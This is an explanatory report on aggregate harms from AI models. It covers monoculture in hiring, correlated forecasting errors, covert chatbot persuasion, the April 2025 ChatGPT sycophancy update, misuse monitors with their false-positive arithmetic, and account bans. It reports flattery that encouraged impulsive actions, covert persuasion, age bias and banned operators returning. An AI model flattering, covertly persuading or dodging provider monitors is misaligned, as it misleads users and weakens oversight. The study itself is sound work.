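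The model covers style but not ideas, and it assumes that authors' preferred styles never change. Its simulations use invented values. Someone who learned to write with an assistant might come to prefer its style, and a personalised assistant would then have less individuality to preserve. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which people's work remained more alike after they lost access to AI, so it is worth testing directly whether authors absorb an assistant's habits.

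### Raising variety without losing quality

The simplest remedy is to reword the request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives, such as asking for an original metaphor or telling the model to avoid the one most models would choose. Under the strongest versions, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share of answers their labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be due to chance. The researchers did not test whether the answers were still good.

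A provider can also raise a model's temperature setting, which makes its choice of words more random. Azad and Baten found that changing the temperature or giving the model a range of personas could bring its variety closer to people's. But Rios-Sialer cites evidence that a higher temperature adds incoherence faster than novelty.

Using several models should increase variety more when the models have different preferences. Nguyen and colleagues tested a mixture of five models with varied personas, and it produced more variety than a single model in most arrangements. Having people do more of the writing also preserved variety but could lower quality. Work was rated higher when the AI finished people's drafts than when people finished the AI's drafts, and copying the AI's output outright saved the most time.

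More variety doesn't always require such a sacrifice. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, offering five ideas improved stories more than offering one, and the stories were no more alike. Personalisation might also help, but stored memories can make models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

Jiang and colleagues argue that developers need to change how they train models. Fortier and colleagues' results suggest that changing fine-tuning alone may not be enough. Sourati and colleagues describe several training methods that increase variety but warn that these methods may change wording more than ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues consider expensive changes to training premature until cheaper methods are better tested.

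Any test of a remedy should count only answers that meet a minimum standard. Suppose an assistant recommends one safe hiking route to everybody, and a new instruction makes it recommend ten routes equally often. The effective number rises from one to ten, but if six of those routes are closed, most walkers are worse off. The retirement savers would lose nothing from different but equally good recommendations, whereas patients who ask about a drug with one safe dose all need the same answer.

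## Measuring harm from shared advice, shared errors and slight slants

Similar answers are not always harmful, so researchers also need to measure how the similarity affects people. A shared adviser can leave everyone worse off even if it is more accurate than the separate advisers it replaces.

Suppose two employers in the same town each want to hire one accountant. One applicant, Ana, is much better than the others, who are all about equally good. An employer's own manager has a 30% chance of ranking Ana below several of the others. A screening tool has a 15% chance of making the same mistake.

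When the two managers work independently, both overlook Ana 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so she gets a job 91% of the time. If both use the tool, they receive the same ranking, and both overlook her whenever it is wrong. Her chance of a job falls to 85%, although each manager now has better advice.

Each employer still has a good reason to use the tool. The table gives one employer's chance of hiring Ana, assuming a coin toss decides who chooses first.

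| This employer uses | Rival uses its manager | Rival uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Its manager | 45.5% | 40.25% |
| The tool | 55.25% | 42.5% |

The tool improves an employer's chance of hiring Ana whether or not the rival uses it. But if both employers adopt it, each has a 42.5% chance of hiring her, compared with 45.5% if neither does.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that, under many standard assumptions about ranking errors, two employers can both choose a more accurate ranking tool and be worse off overall. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower. Their proof requires two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice on the same list. Second,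 the employer who hires second must do better when the first employer's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate tool that both employers would choose even though it reduces their combined welfare.

The loss from sharing a tool may be small. In one calculation, where three firms choose from four candidates whose quality ranges from 0 to 1, the average quality of a hire is about 0.551 if every firm uses the tool and 0.552 if every firm relies on people. In another, with two firms and three candidates, the shared tool lowers the total quality of hires by about 4%. Under one common model of ranking errors, sharing a tool makes no difference, and under another it can help when there are 15 candidates. In Ana's town, both employers would be better off with a tool that overlooked her less than 9% of the time.

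Later theory puts an upper limit on the damage. Thejaswi and colleagues cite a proof that, in matching markets, the best possible total value is at most twice what people achieve when they all follow shared advice out of self-interest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also derives a limit for hiring markets and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in its model. A worst-case limit of two is only modest reassurance, because losing half the value would still be serious. None of this work measured real employers, and Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that such a loss would be hard to notice because nothing visibly breaks.

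### When every employer rejects the same person

An average can also hide who bears the loss. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use the term "outcome homogenization" for the extent to which the same people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. They measure it as

H = (share of people whom everyone rejects) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ),

where fᵢ is the share that decision-maker i rejects. If three employers each reject half of all applicants independently, 12.5% of applicants will get three rejections. If the real figure is 30%, H is 2.4. The employers have filled the same number of jobs in both cases, but the rejections fall more heavily on the same people.

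A high H isn't always unfair, since every law firm should turn down an applicant who has no licence to practise. It is more worrying when firms reject an applicant because of the same mistake or prejudice. Human prejudice varies between employers, so a rejected applicant may do better elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. If all firms used one biased tool, applicants would have fewer chances to avoid its bias.

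Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components make outcomes more alike. Sharing training data reliably made programs fail the same people more often. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers had adapted the model to each task.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, ran a larger test on ten openly available language models from different developers. Each model chose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers changed one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age, and left everything else the same. They counted an applicant as "systemically excluded" if at least nine of the ten models picked that person less than half the time.

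If the models had decided by independent coin tosses, about 1% of applicants would have met that definition. The actual share was 5.6% for base models and 17.3% for the same models after post-training (all stages of fine-tuning).

Most of that rise came from the models agreeing for reasons other than demographic bias, probably because they had become better at judging qualifications. Skills, job titles and degrees explained 16.5% of the variation in the post-trained models' choices, up from 9.3%. Employers would welcome better judgment of qualifications, and one of two applicants has to lose, so 17.3% isn't the share of applicants who were treated unfairly.

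The age results are stronger evidence of harm. Post-training lowered older applicants' chance of selection by 3.6 percentage points on average, and the chance fell in eight of the ten models. After post-training, the systemic exclusion rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones with identical qualifications. In one family of models, the bias grew during supervised fine-tuning, which also improved the model's judgement of qualifications more than any other stage. A developer therefore can't skip that stage to avoid the bias without losing that improvement.

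The applicants were short, synthetic profiles, and no employer acted on the choices. Real employers may use larger models, write their own criteria or have people review the results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also used a simulation, with firms screening résumés using the same model or different ones. According to Bone and colleagues, it found that some applicants were rejected by every model, so using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

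### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A person who doubts one assistant's prediction might ask two others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested how much that would help on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the chance of a "yes", and Spiro compared their errors once the outcomes were known.

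The errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula used earlier for correlated requests, three such forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites earlier research that found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

That comparison probably exaggerates the shared bias, because some errors come from events that nobody could predict. Two perfect forecasters who gave a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would make identical errors on every toss. A better baseline would be individual people's errors on the same 568 questions. The direction of the errors is clearer evidence of a shared bias, since all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

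Correlated errors hurt people only if people act on them. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Human forecasts moved towards the forecasts the models would have produced, but mostly because both were getting closer to the truth. The remaining effect was small and statistically uncertain.

The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it doesn't show that people were unaffected. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them. Someone who knows nothing about a subject might rely on a model far more.

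### Small pushes on many people

Even when answers differ, an assistant may push many people slightly in one direction. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the most direct test of such a push on political opinion. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

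| | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's attitudes vary. On the attitude scale, one open conversation had about 11 times the effect of eight weeks of covert influence, and about 21 times the effect on the yes-or-no question.

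The 1-point estimate of the covert effect is imprecise. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two percentages near 50% would have a margin of error of about four points either way. Researchers can reduce that margin by adjusting for people's earlier opinions.

In a population of a billion, a net change of one percentage point would mean that ten million people gave a different answer. On an evenly divided question, it would turn a 50–50 split into 51–49.

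But the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot could move ten million people toward one side. The chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. If both groups were the same size and moved by the same amount, the population's average opinion wouldn't change. We also can't multiply the eight-week result to get a yearly one, because the effect might fade, level off or grow.

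The chatbot was also trying to persuade people, so an accidental political slant would probably have less effect. The effect may be different for choices on which people have no settled opinion. Someone who has never thought about heat pumps might buy the first one an assistant recommends, and an experiment on political attitudes can't measure how often that happens.

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with openly persuasive chatbots probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force users into such conversations. People who do have them may stay persuaded for some time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

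Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that AI moved people's views about five points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did in one study of nearly 20,000 conversations, but sees no evidence of comparable persuasion in the real world. This is a reasonable argument against very large effects but a weaker one against small effects, because an ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points and wouldn't reveal a one-point change.

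### Slants that cancel in the average

Some slants differ from user to user. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post on Princeton University's CITP Blog, describes an audit of 160 people's ChatGPT accounts just before the 2026 midterm elections. Each account received the same questions twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. The repetition let the researchers separate the effect of memory from ChatGPT's normal variation.

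With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. ChatGPT almost never told anyone how to vote, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. In a sample with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, these slants would largely cancel. An auditor who checked only the overall average might conclude that the answers were neutral, so auditors also have to compare groups of users.

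CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports a follow-up from about a week after the election, in which the answers leaned more consistently in one direction. Participants named an issue they cared about and asked ChatGPT whom they should have voted for. It named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of 576 before the election, and most of the candidates it named were Democrats. That alone doesn't prove bias, because some candidates may have matched the stated priorities better. Both sets of results are preliminary, and neither measures how people voted.

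### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A careful reviewer would have objected to some of those replies, so the harm was only partly aggregate. But mild praise for a weak business plan might seem harmless in one conversation, and ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

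The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which compares users given a new version with users of the old one. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, each of which seemed useful on its own. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. Testing each change separately might not have revealed this.

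The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began a full rollback on 28 April. It caught the problem quickly, but through early usage, user feedback and other internal signals rather than its planned tests. It hasn't published an estimate of how many people made worse decisions because of the update.

The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, which is a poor way to detect harm from flattery. To find out whether the advice hurt people, OpenAI would have needed to ask about later events, such as whether users regretted a decision or had quarrelled with a friend.

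A held-back group can reveal effects that take longer to appear. The company randomly chooses some users, perhaps 1%, to keep the old version for several months after everyone else switches. It can then compare, for example, how much the two groups rely on the assistant or how good their decisions are. The company should not withhold an urgent safety fix for this comparison. The results will be misleading if people in the held-back group often use the new version on someone else's account.

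### Effects that pass between users

Even a long A/B test with the right measure can give the wrong answer when one person's use of an assistant affects other people. The error is large in the example of the two employers who want to hire Ana. If an experimenter gives the tool to one randomly chosen employer in each of many such towns, employers with the tool hire the best applicant 55.25% of the time and their rivals 40.25%, so the tool appears to improve an employer's chances by 15 points. But when both employers have the tool, each one's chances are three points lower than when neither has it.

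The test is misleading because rivals' use of the tool has already hurt the employers without it, so those employers don't show what conditions were like before the tool existed. For the retirement savers, the comparison could hide a loss completely. If an assistant leads half of them to sell the same fund and the price drops, savers in the other half who own that fund lose money too, so the difference between the groups might be close to zero.

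Randomising whole communities or markets can solve this. An experimenter would give the tool to both employers in some towns and to neither in others. Average success would be 42.5% in towns with the tool and 45.5% in towns without it, which reveals the loss. Adding towns where only one employer has the tool would show how the harm spreads to employers without it, whose success rate falls from 45.5% to 40.25% when their rival has it.

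The communities have to be fairly separate. A local labour market might be separate enough for accountants but not for programmers who apply for remote jobs across the country. A national investment fund has one price everywhere, so giving savers in different towns different advice wouldn't create an unaffected comparison group. Researchers would have to rely on historical data or simulations, which both require stronger assumptions.

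A staggered release is often more practical because everyone gets the new version eventually. The provider releases it to regions in a random order, and regions that are still waiting serve as the comparison. If the provider chose the order for convenience, perhaps starting with rich cities, existing differences between regions could be mistaken for effects of the update. The comparison also ends when the last region gets the new version, so it can miss slow changes.

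If an update's effect grows over time, analysts can miss it by comparing a region that just got the update with one that already had it. Suppose an update reaches the north in January and the south in February, and raises the rate of some harmful behaviour by one point for every month of use. During February, the rate rises by one point in both regions, so an analyst who used the north as the comparison for the south would find no effect, even though the update caused both increases. The analyst should compare the south with regions that don't have the update yet.

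ChatGPT's original launch allowed no staggered comparison of this kind, so Spiro had to compare forecasts from before and after a single date. This makes it hard to separate AI's influence from everything else that happened that winter.

### How many people a study needs

Small effects require large studies. A standard formula for the number of people in each of two equal groups is

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²,

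where p is the share of people who give a certain answer and δ is the change that researchers want to detect. The number 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a share of 50% and a change of one percentage point, n = 0.5 × 7.84 / 0.0001, or about 39,200.

| Change from 50% | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,600 |
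| 1 point | about 39,200 |
| 0.1 points | about 3.9 million |

Asking people the same question before the experiment can reduce the number of participants needed. If their earlier answers explain three-quarters of the variation in the later ones, about 9,800 people per group would be enough to detect a one-point change.

Randomising towns has the opposite effect and increases the sample needed, because people in the same town share employers, local news and much else. If a study surveys m people in each town and their answers have a correlation of ρ, it needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many people as it would if it randomised individuals. With 1,000 people per town and a ρ of only 0.01, it needs about 11 times as many people, or roughly 430 towns in each group. Even with more people per town, it would still need at least about 390 towns in each group.

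A large AI company has enough users for such a study, but its records don't show how people voted or whether they found work. The company would have to survey users or get records from another source.

### Harm to people and harm in simulations

Covert political persuasion has the most direct evidence of the effects in this section, because Velez and colleagues randomly assigned real people and measured their opinions. They found little change. The April 2025 update also reached real users, but OpenAI described the update's behaviour without measuring the harm it caused.

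The evidence on hiring is about what models would do. Bone and colleagues show that post-trained models agree more with one another and share a bias against older applicants, but their study doesn't measure how many older people have lost jobs as a result. They cite a UK survey in which 62% of companies used AI for hiring, though a company can use AI without letting it decide whom to reject.

Much of the argument about financial markets relies on theory and older examples. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote legal scholars who blamed lenders' increasingly similar credit checks for failures when the economy changed. Jo and colleagues cite work suggesting that firms with similar pricing algorithms may keep prices high without agreeing to do so. These examples make harm from shared financial advice plausible, but they don't measure what happens when many savers ask the same assistant. None of the experiments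 described here followed investors or patients who had received shared advice.

A single employer can't collect the missing evidence on hiring, because it knows which applicants it rejected but not whether every other employer rejected them too. Bone and colleagues therefore propose that regulators run standardised audits and compare the results across firms.

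## Deciding when a pattern justifies action

When an audit or a monitor reveals a suspicious pattern, somebody has to decide whether to act on it. For campaigns, that decision depends largely on how many of the monitor's flags are wrong.

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 belong to campaigns. Its monitor catches 66% of the campaign conversations and wrongly flags 1.5% of the rest. It therefore flags 660 campaign conversations and 149,985 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 228 is correct.

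Those rates are close to the clustering monitor's results in its heavier test traffic, but the true precision could be much lower. Brown and colleagues counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests, but counted false alarms by conversation. If the 1,000 conversations came from 50 campaigns, catching 66% of the campaigns could mean as few as 33 correct flags, or about one in every 4,500 flags.

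On a test set in which half the conversations belonged to campaigns, 98% of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

### What a stricter check adds

Now suppose a slower, more careful model rereads every flagged conversation and keeps 80% of the real cases and 1% of the harmless ones. Human investigators then examine what remains and keep 95% of the real cases and 5% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Campaign conversations left | Harmless conversations left | Share that belongs to campaigns |
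|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| After the monitor | 660 | 149,985 | 0.4% |
| After the stricter model | 528 | 1,500 | 26% |
| After the investigators | 502 | 75 | 87% |

At five minutes per conversation, investigators would need more than 12,500 hours to read everything the monitor flagged. After the stricter model filters those conversations, they need about 170 hours. By that point, nearly half the campaign conversations have been filtered out, though investigators who find one part of a campaign can search for the rest.

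A provider has to measure the 1% figure on conversations that the monitor has already flagged, since these are harder to judge than ordinary traffic. If the stricter model kept 10% of the harmless conversations instead of 1%, about 15,000 of them would remain and only 3% of its flags would be correct. A check that uses new evidence, such as payment records, is more likely to clear innocent users than another model reading the same text.

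### How sure a provider should be

Let p be the probability that a flag is correct, B the harm that a response prevents when the flag is correct, and C the harm it does when the flag is wrong. The response does more good than harm on average if pB > (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (B + C).

To justify acting on the monitor's flags alone, B would have to be about 227 times C. A closer look at a conversation might meet that standard, because it does little harm to an innocent user, but a ban usually wouldn't. For the flags that remain after the stricter model's check, B needs to be only about 2.8 times C.

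Nobody can measure B and C exactly, but the inequality shows why a provider needs a range of responses. The table gives a reasonable minimum standard of evidence for each response. These standards are not any company's published rules.

| Response | Evidence needed | Whom a mistake hurts | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer review | One weak flag | A user whose private conversation a stranger may read | Unlikely, since the user may never know |
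| Refused request | A flag that a stricter check confirms | Someone with an honest need for the answer | Access programmes for some professionals |
| Identity check | Signs that one person runs several accounts | People without accepted documents | Limited; nobody can override a failed OpenAI check |
| Ban on a whole cluster | Evidence of both the links and the harmful purpose, reviewed by a person | Everyone wrongly placed in the cluster | A form or a request for review |
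| Warning to other companies | Evidence that the other company can check for itself | A user who may lose several services at once | Difficult if the user doesn't know who sent the warning |
| Report to authorities | Specific signs of a serious crime or danger | Someone whom the police wrongly investigate | The provider can't undo the report |

A refusal can hurt the people it is meant to protect. OpenAI estimates in *Scam operations* (2025) that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. A rule that refused every conversation containing a scam message could mostly turn away potential victims.

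OpenAI can also disable an account if its owner doesn't complete a requested identity check, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, a Vietnamese news article from Kiến Thức.

### Evidence for a ban

Some links are strong enough to support a ban. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of accounts whose activity overlapped with that of known hackers. In at least one case, the email address for a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

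Shared content is weaker evidence that two operations are connected, because anybody can copy an image. An X account in the Tech and Tariffs campaign posted images that fake accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had already shared. OpenAI called this overlap "insufficient" to establish a connection between the two operations.

OpenAI has also banned accounts whose requests looked fairly ordinary. A small group, probably in China, asked ChatGPT for emails inviting American officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. OpenAI acknowledged that some requests resembled normal recruitment, and it couldn't tell whether anyone had sent the emails. But the users posed as a Hong Kong consultancy while using the Chinese characters typical of the mainland, and one wanted live face-swapping software. Each detail could be innocent, but together they make deception a reasonable conclusion.

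A correctly identified cluster can still contain people who deserve help. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia in which some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts, so some of the people running the scams may have been trafficked. Banning their accounts may protect the scam's targets, but it does not help workers who cannot leave.

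### When a ban is wrong

On 18 April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Anthropic's notice cited a high volume of signals that violated the usage policy and said staff had reviewed them. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reports that Belo's technology chief, Pato Molina, did not know which rule the company had supposedly broken.

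Anthropic restored the accounts more than 15 hours after Molina complained on X, and apologised, according to Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions*. Molina called the suspension a false positive. Whatever triggered the signals, human review evidently did not prevent the mistake, and dozens of employees lost access to a tool they used for work.

OpenAI disabled the account of a security researcher known as log4j on 23 October 2026, about two days after he wrote about gaining full control of his own Samsung television. CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026) reports that the notice gave only the label "Cyber Abuse" and a button to appeal. It is hard to rebut an accusation that doesn't identify the activity.

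OpenAI restored the account after 11 days and told him it had been "incorrectly deactivated", as 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) reports. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the television project caused the ban. In IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, an OpenAI engineer says that such blocks are largely accidental and that the company doesn't prohibit reverse engineering.

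Molina and log4j both had public audiences, which may have helped them. Other users have given conflicting, unverified accounts of OpenAI's appeals. According to CafeF, one said the company rejected an appeal in less than an hour with a standard letter, while another said repeated appeals restored an account in about 20 minutes.

Banned users can log in to Anthropic's appeal form, and organisations on hold have a separate review button. Anthropic's help page, *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, says that banned users can usually export their data, although the violation may limit what they can retrieve. Exporting data would reduce the harm of a mistaken ban, but a company that relies on the tool every day would still lose access to it.

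Anthropic also publishes totals. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,500 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 4% | 11% |

The rise from 4% to 11% could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or heard from more honest users. None of these figures is a false-positive rate. Some accounts were banned because the user was in an unsupported country or broke the terms in another way, and about 97% of banned accounts produced no appeal. A fraudster with thousands of accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, but an innocent person may also decide not to appeal.

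Hostile groups may try to cause wrongful bans. The person linked to Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to edit status reports claimed that operators had filed thousands of complaints against Hui Bo, a target on X. OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account, but it couldn't confirm that the complaints were real or had caused the restriction. A provider would be easy to manipulate if it counted every complaint as independent evidence.

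### When to tell the police

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user in Canada over activity related to violence. It considered telling the police but decided the case didn't meet its standard of an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities*. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

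The activity was alarming enough for a ban, so this probably wasn't a harm visible only in aggregate, but it shows how much depends on the threshold for contacting the police. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* describes a letter in which OpenAI told Canadian ministers that it had since made this standard more flexible, so that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI contacts the police.

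OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Without knowing how many referrals led the police to a real danger, outsiders can't tell whether the new threshold is too low or still too high. OpenAI could include those results in the Community Safety Report it plans to publish in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

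In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, the Korean lawyer 정 (2026) explains that a company may face negligence claims if it doesn't report a user and privacy claims if it does. Victims and their families have sued OpenAI for failing to report the Tumbler Ridge user, and the provincial government has filed its own case. 정 recommends settling in advance who decides whether to report and by what criteria, then keeping a record that nobody can alter.

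Misuse split across conversations would make the decision harder, because a police officer who read any one of them would see nothing wrong. The provider would also have to hand over its evidence for linking the conversations, which might include information about innocent people in the same group.

### Banned operators come back

The benefit of a ban, B in the inequality, depends on how long it keeps an operator away. OpenAI first reported on a Russian operation called Stop News in October 2024. A year later, it banned another set of accounts producing material for websites posing as the same news outlets in Africa and Britain.

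OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the operators had begun generating far fewer images and more scripts for short news videos. They also used other companies' AI tools to make videos, so OpenAI could not have stopped the whole operation alone. The French agency VIGINUM noted that the operation's use of AI images had fallen drastically since OpenAI and Meta published their findings. Exposure seems to have changed how the operators worked without making them stop.

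Their audience remained small. The main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. On TikTok, one of the 56 videos reached 63,300 views, while another had 87.

OpenAI lowered its rating of the operation from Category Three to Category Two on the Breakout Scale. The original rating relied largely on apparent partnerships with British websites, but researchers later found that these were probably fictional and that the operators had added content without the site owners' knowledge. The lower rating therefore isn't evidence that the first ban worked.

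Like Stop News, the influence operation STORM-2035 returned, and OpenAI listed it as a repeat offender in June 2025. By that October, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, but two known returns wouldn't give a reliable return rate, because a company can count only the operators it recognises. For example, the Tumbler Ridge user had a second ChatGPT account, which Global News says OpenAI discovered only after the police had named the attacker.

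A ban may still be worth the effort if it is quick and reaches the accounts that spread the material. The operators of the campaign against Sanae Takaichi said that social platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. OpenAI found little engagement with the posts that remained, although they might have drawn little even without the removals.

### What sharing between companies has achieved

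In 2025, OpenAI and Meta disrupted a scam in which criminals in Cambodia used ChatGPT to write a text message with a link to WhatsApp. The criminals then moved people to Telegram, assigned them TikTok videos to like, and asked them to deposit cryptocurrency. Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025) explains that moving people between services gives each company only a limited view of the scam.

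OpenAI says that it and Meta each supplied information that contributed to further investigation and enforcement. A lead from WhatsApp later alerted OpenAI to the Cambodian network with possible trafficking victims, and OpenAI then passed further signals to other companies and the authorities.

These cases show that a lead from one company can expose accounts at another, but they don't show how much fraud this prevented. WhatsApp banned more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, but Meta presents the bans as WhatsApp's own work rather than a result of the exchange with OpenAI. In the later case, OpenAI estimated from the scammers' messages that they may have contacted hundreds of people, but it couldn't verify the victims' losses.

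Scam centres also try to recover from bans. After WhatsApp removed one operation's fake investment groups, the operators prepared messages blaming the removal on false reports by a competitor. Companies could measure whether sharing leads helps by comparing how long scams last with and without a shared lead, and by recording how many leads turn out to be wrong. A company that receives a lead should look for evidence in its own records before banning anyone.

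### When there is nobody to ban

None of these responses would help the retirement savers who all buy the same fund, because nobody did anything wrong. The provider has to change the model or the product, for instance by spreading recommendations across equally good funds.

OpenAI's new limits on information about past mass attacks are an example of a product-wide change, although their purpose is to prevent violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) explains that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about the attacks, regardless of age or reason for asking. OpenAI doesn't have to decide which users are dangerous, but a historian with a good reason to ask gets less detail too. The historian has no accusation to appeal and can only try to persuade OpenAI to change the rule.

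When few topics have a real slant, false alarms can outnumber correct findings. Suppose a provider tests an assistant's answers on 1,000 topics for slant, and 20 are really slanted. If the test detects 80% of real slants and has a 5% false-positive rate, it will on average find 16 real slants and raise 49 false alarms. The provider could then repeat the test with fresh answers on those 65 topics. On average, about 13 real slants and two or three false alarms would remain, so about 84% of the remaining findings would be correct.

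A repeat test works better here than for campaigns because the provider can generate as many new answers as it needs, whereas an investigator who rereads a penetration tester's conversations sees the same ambiguous evidence.

The provider can also test a correction on a few users before releasing it to everyone, and undo it if answers get worse, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT. It can therefore reasonably act on less certain evidence than a ban requires. But a bad correction could affect hundreds of millions of people, so the provider should measure its effects as carefully as those of the original problem.

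### Questions for an outside judge

Someone who reads a claim that a company or a research team can detect aggregate harm should ask five questions:

1. What did they group together: conversations, accounts or whole campaigns?
2. What evidence connects the members of each group, and how often would strangers produce the same evidence?
3. What harmless traffic did they test? Brown and colleagues took theirs from records of coding agents and web tasks, which reveal little about how a monitor would treat a union or a residents' association. A good test includes innocent groups that resemble campaigns.
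4. What was the false-positive rate, and how many people would it affect in real traffic?
5. What happened when the accounts changed? A monitor that works only until an operator opens a new account may catch the same campaign repeatedly and count each time as a success.

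## Looking across accounts while protecting privacy

Cross-account analysis requires a provider to keep records about all its users, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. These records include details that link accounts, along with the conversations themselves or something derived from them, such as summaries, embeddings or scores.

### What providers keep, and for how long

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar data retention rules. Those in the table come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* and developer guide. The API connects other companies' software to a model.

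| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Incognito or temporary chats | Up to 30 days (business accounts) | Up to 30 days |
| Business traffic through the API | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Content that breaks the rules | Up to 2 years, and classifier scores up to 7 years, once a safety system flags it | Longer than 30 days where necessary to prevent harm (API) |

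The longest retention periods apply mostly to content that looks harmful by itself, which is the least useful kind for finding aggregate harm. If the fraudster requests an invoice template through the API on 1 March and a supplier list on 20 April, the provider has normally deleted the template by then. A consumer account would still contain both chats, unless the fraudster deleted the first one straight away.

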